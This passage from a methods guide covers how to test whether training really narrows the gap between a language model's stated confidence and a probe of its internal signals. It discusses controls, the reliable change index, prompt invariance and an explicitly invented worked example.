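5. Measure the report and the probe several times on each question, because a single measurement can't show how much of a later change is noise.

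The choice of layer alone can greatly change the size of the gap. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, a probe reading the last token of the answer had an AUROC of 0.619 at the first layer and 0.837 at the middle layer. The untrained model's verbal confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, so the gap was 0.065 at the first layer and 0.283 at the middle layer. A team that switched from the middle layer to the first could report closing 77% of the gap without any training.

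A study should also report which tokens its probes read. In a check of 12 cases, Duan found that fine-tuning lowered the AUROC of frozen probes by 0.082 when they read the model's response, but by only 0.030 when they read the prompt.

Naming the metric in advance stops a team from picking whichever one changed. In *Quantisation Reshapes the Metacognitive Geometry of Language Models*, training doubled the difference in average confidence between right and wrong answers to science questions, from 0.076 to 0.152. But meta-d′ did not change reliably (−0.041, 95% interval −0.460 to 0.422).

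A study needs fresh questions because a model can overfit to the ones it was trained on. *When Words Fall Short* (2026) tracks a model as it is trained to estimate confidence. Its Brier score on the training questions kept improving, while its score on unfamiliar question sets worsened from 0.184 to 0.258.

Researchers also need to refit the probe several times to measure the noise in its weights. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that the standard deviation of probe AUROC across random seeds was below 0.02 for 10 of 11 models, but about 0.20 for some probes applied to a different dataset. If researchers train many probes and keep the best, the error bars should also include the luck of that selection, as *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) explains.

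### After changing the model

1. Score the report and the probe separately against the right answers, because the gap can't show which of them moved.
2. Give results for both a frozen and a refitted probe, because a frozen probe alone can't distinguish signal loss from representation drift.
3. Give the model's accuracy, because a model that answers differently also makes different mistakes.
4. Give the share of replies at the extremes of the scale, because a saturated report can't rank answers well.
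5. Put a control through the same measurements, because some changes would have happened anyway.
6. Give all these results on the fresh questions.

The control can be the original model measured again, which shows how much scores change through noise and regression to the mean. A copy trained on shuffled targets also shows what fine-tuning does by itself. Training more than one copy helps. When Duan repeated the same fine-tuning with three random seeds, the median change in a probe's AUROC varied by up to 0.024.

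If the probe supplied the targets, as in Miao and Ungar's steering experiment, only the right answers can show whether the reports improved.

### Is the change larger than the noise?

Clinical psychologists face the same question when a patient's score changes during therapy. Jacobson and colleagues proposed an answer in 1984, now called the reliable change index. Blampied, in *Reliable change and the reliable change index*, explains how to calculate it:

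standard error of measurement = s·√(1 − reliability)

standard error of the difference = √2 · standard error of measurement

reliable change index = (second score − first score) / standard error of the difference

Here s is the standard deviation of scores before treatment or in a control group. If nothing has really changed, noise pushes the index above 1.96 or below −1.96 only 5% of the time, so a change counts as reliable when its index is beyond either limit.

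Suppose the gaps on individual questions have a standard deviation of 0.15 and a reliability of 0.5, and one question's gap falls from 0.40 to 0.20. The standard error of measurement is 0.15 × √0.5, or 0.106, and the standard error of the difference is 0.15. The reliable change index is −0.20 / 0.15, or −1.33, so measurement error alone could explain the change, even though the gap has halved. The gap would have to fall by at least 0.29 for the change to count as reliable. Averaging four runs before and four after reduces the standard error of the difference to 0.075, and the same fall then gives an index of −2.67.

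If the number of runs differs before and after, the standard error has to reflect that. *Practicing with Language Models Cultivates Human Empathic Communication* (2026) makes this adjustment for people who had one conversation before training and two after, and estimates the noise from the control group.

A team that picked the question for its large gap should also expect some regression to the mean. *Social cognitive training among individuals with schizophrenia* subtracts the control group's average change before dividing. The same subtraction would work here if the control's gaps came from the same selected questions. Even without selection, about 50 of 1,000 unchanged questions will pass the cutoff by chance.

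A study that makes a claim about the average gap should divide the change in the average by the standard error of that change, which is usually much smaller than the standard error for a single question.

### The index applied to language models

*Beyond the Mean* (Cacioli, 2026) used the index to compare versions of two small open models. Each version answered each of 2,000 MMLU-Pro questions ten times, and the score for each question was the share of those answers that were correct.

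| | Llama 3 to Llama 3.1 | Qwen 2.5 to Qwen 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Change in overall accuracy | +1.6 points | +2.8 points |
| Standard error of the difference | 0.085 | 0.055 |
| Smallest reliable change | 0.167 | 0.107 |
| Questions reliably improved | 11.0% | 15.3% |
| Questions reliably worse | 10.3% | 12.7% |
| No reliable change | 78.7% | 72.0% |

Overall accuracy rose only slightly, but accuracy on individual questions changed more, rising on some and falling on others. Among questions that changed reliably, the median change was 0.50 for Llama and 0.90 for Qwen. An average gap between reports and probes could hide similar changes.

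The study also shows the risk of relying on one answer per question. Cacioli had one answer to each question from each Llama version, generated with sampling randomness turned off. Between versions, that answer switched between right and wrong on 329 questions, but 83 of these showed no reliable change over ten samples. Comparing single answers also missed 179 of the 425 questions that did change reliably.

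However, the index probably flags too many questions here. Chalmers and Campbell (2025), in *Including Empirical Prior Information in the Reliable Change Index*, explain that using one standard error for the whole scale makes the test too strict near the ends and too lenient in the middle. The problem is severe in Cacioli's data because many questions were always answered correctly or always answered incorrectly. These questions have almost no noise, so they lower the shared standard error.

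Suppose a model's true accuracy on a question is 50% in both versions. Two sets of ten samples will differ by at least two right answers about half the time. A difference of 0.2 is above the cutoff for both pairs of models, so the index would label about half of such unchanged questions as reliably changed. A better standard error for each question is:

√(p₀(1 − p₀)/10 + p₁(1 − p₁)/10)

Here p₀ and p₁ are the shares of correct answers before and after. For a rise from 0.4 to 0.6, the standard error is 0.22 and the index is 0.9. With Llama's shared standard error, the index would be 2.4.

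Changes as large as Qwen's median of 0.90 are clearly not noise, but the Llama counts are less reliable. Cacioli compares 321 improved and 270 worsened questions with a chance threshold of 229, but the percentages in the table imply only about 220 and 206, both below that threshold.

### Do both measurements mean the same thing?

Even a change well beyond the noise is hard to interpret if the measure has changed. Psychologists use the term measurement invariance for the requirement that someone with the same true level of a trait should get the same score, on average, on both occasions. Van De Schoot, Schmidt and colleagues (2015), in *Measurement Invariance*, discuss this requirement for comparisons between groups and over time. *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology* extends it to comparisons between versions of a model.

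Training a model to report its confidence better deliberately changes how it uses the scale, so its reports can't be fully invariant. But the questions, prompts and scoring can stay the same, and the right answers provide a standard that doesn't depend on how the model uses the scale.

A rating of wellbeing has no such standard. Therapy can change how patients feel, but it can also change how they understand a questionnaire, which psychologists call response shift. *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* describes a 1979 study by Howard and colleagues in which people rated themselves as more dogmatic after a course meant to reduce dogmatism, although they said in interviews that the course had helped. The researchers suspected that the course had changed people's standards. They proposed asking people afterwards to rate their earlier selves, so that both ratings would use the new standard.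 A rough equivalent for a language model would be to have the trained version rate saved conversations from the original.

Prompts need to stay fixed because the confidence a model reports can depend on the format in which it is asked. Ghosh and colleagues had required their three confidence formats to correlate at 0.60 or more, and no pair came close. When a model stated a confidence of 90 or higher in one format, it passed on the same question 26.8% of the time in another. A prompt that works for one version of a model may also fail for another. They couldn't compare the base version of Qwen2.5-7B with the version trained to follow instructions, because the base version used essentially only two of the five worded confidence labels.

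Smaller changes to a prompt often do less damage. *Calibration Is Not Enough* (2026) reports average robustness scores of 0.913 when the request for confidence changed and 0.986 when the request for an answer changed, though models of 32 billion parameters or fewer did worse. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) also finds strong agreement between number and word scales when models rate their own competence, especially in larger models. The models Ghosh and colleagues tested were all small, which may partly explain the contrast.

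Still, even a modest effect of prompt wording can matter. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) finds that equivalent prompts can shift a model's confidence in a fixed answer enough to change a decision based on a cutoff. Changing the prompt can also change the answer itself. In *Equal Difficulty, Unequal Confidence* (2026), models chose the same option under a verbal-confidence prompt and a token-probability prompt on only 73% of exam questions in African languages.

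A team that has to change its prompt should therefore run both prompts on both versions of the model.

### An invented study from start to finish

Suppose a team trains a model to state its chance of being right, and the gap in AUROC falls from 0.25 to 0.10. The team used 4,000 fresh questions and the same prompt throughout. It trained three copies on the real targets and three on shuffled targets, and averaged the results for each group:

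| | Original model | Real targets | Shuffled targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report AUROC | 0.57 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| Frozen probe AUROC | 0.82 | 0.74 | 0.76 |
| Refitted probe AUROC | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Accuracy | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Replies of 95% or higher | 88% | 61% | 87% |
| **Gap, frozen probe** | 0.25 | 0.10 | 0.17 |
| **Gap, refitted probe** | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.22 |

The team could report that it closed 60% of the gap. But the gap also fell by 0.08 in the control, whose targets contained no information about which answers were right. The other rows show where the fall of 0.15 came from:

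| Part of the fall | Size | How to calculate it |
|---|---|---|
| Better reporting caused by the targets | 0.05 | Report with real targets minus report with shuffled targets |
| Report's gain from training in general | 0.02 | Report with shuffled targets minus original report |
| Representation drift | 0.06 | Refitted probe minus frozen probe, real targets |
| Unexplained fall in the probe | 0.02 | Original probe minus refitted probe, real targets |

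With 4,000 questions and 60% accuracy, a report AUROC of about 0.6 has a standard error of roughly 0.009. The difference between the two groups' reports has a standard error of about 0.013, so the 95% interval for the gain of 0.05 is 0.025 to 0.075. The individual copies' scores don't overlap either, since the lowest with real targets is 0.63 and the highest with shuffled targets is 0.60. Accuracy stayed the same, so a change in the number of mistakes doesn't explain the gain. Both groups started from the same model, which avoids Lord's paradox.

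The unexplained 0.02 might come from signal loss, noise from refitting the probe, or a change in which answers are wrong. The team should leave the cause undecided.

The reports got better at separating right answers from wrong ones, but the targets account for only a third of the fall in the gap. The reports covered 28% of the distance to the original probe's score, or 20% after subtracting the control's gain. The team would need to compare the reports with a difficulty baseline before claiming that the model had got better at reporting on itself.

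### Which explanation fits?

These are the patterns to look for when a gap narrows:

| Explanation | Report, judged by right answers | Probe | Other evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better report | Improves by more than the noise and more than in the control | Refitted probe holds | The gain appears on fresh questions, with accuracy steady |
| Signal loss | Little change | Frozen and refitted probes both fall | Other kinds of probe fail too, and mapping new activations back to the old ones doesn't help |
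| Representation drift | Little change | Frozen probe falls, refitted probe holds | Mapping the activations back restores the frozen probe |
| Scale limits | AUROC barely changes, or rises while the probe's has little room to | Often close to an AUROC of 1 | Replies pile up at one value, the gap doesn't narrow in d′, or only ECE improves as accuracy rises |
| Regression to the mean | No average improvement over all questions | No average change over all questions | Only questions picked for large gaps improve, and they improve as much in an untreated control |
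| Undecided | Change is within the noise, or the prompt changed | No refitted probe, or its change is within the noise | No control, or too few wrong answers |

More than one row can apply to the same study. The invented study, for example, had a better report, drift and an undecided remainder. If a study makes a claim about how the gap relates to something else, such as whether the answer is wrong, its analysis should also include the report and the probe as separate variables, as in polynomial regression.

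### What can someone conclude from the reports alone?

People without access to a model's activations can't measure the gap, but with an answer key they can still find out whether the reports improved. They need to give both versions the same fresh questions and prompt, run each version several times, and compare accuracy, AUROC, calibration and the share of extreme replies. The older version must still be available, or the team must have saved enough of its replies. These measurements can show that a new version's confidence is more useful, but not whether its internal signal changed.

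Agreement between repeated answers can serve as a second signal. On the 842 questions where Ghosh and colleagues had all three signals, agreement among ten answers had a Brier score of 0.147, compared with 0.152 for the probe and 0.171 for verbal confidence. Measuring agreement takes about ten times as much computation as a single answer, and it fails when a model keeps giving the same wrong answer. A narrowing gap between verbal confidence and agreement therefore needs the same checks as a narrowing gap between verbal confidence and a probe.

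Without an answer key, reports support much weaker conclusions. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a questionnaire that gave stable, reliable results for five traits. For four, the models' self-ratings predicted neither how people perceived their behaviour nor objective measures of it. Part of the mismatch may come from comparing questionnaire answers with open conversation, but the result shows that a model can describe itself consistently without describing its behaviour accurately.
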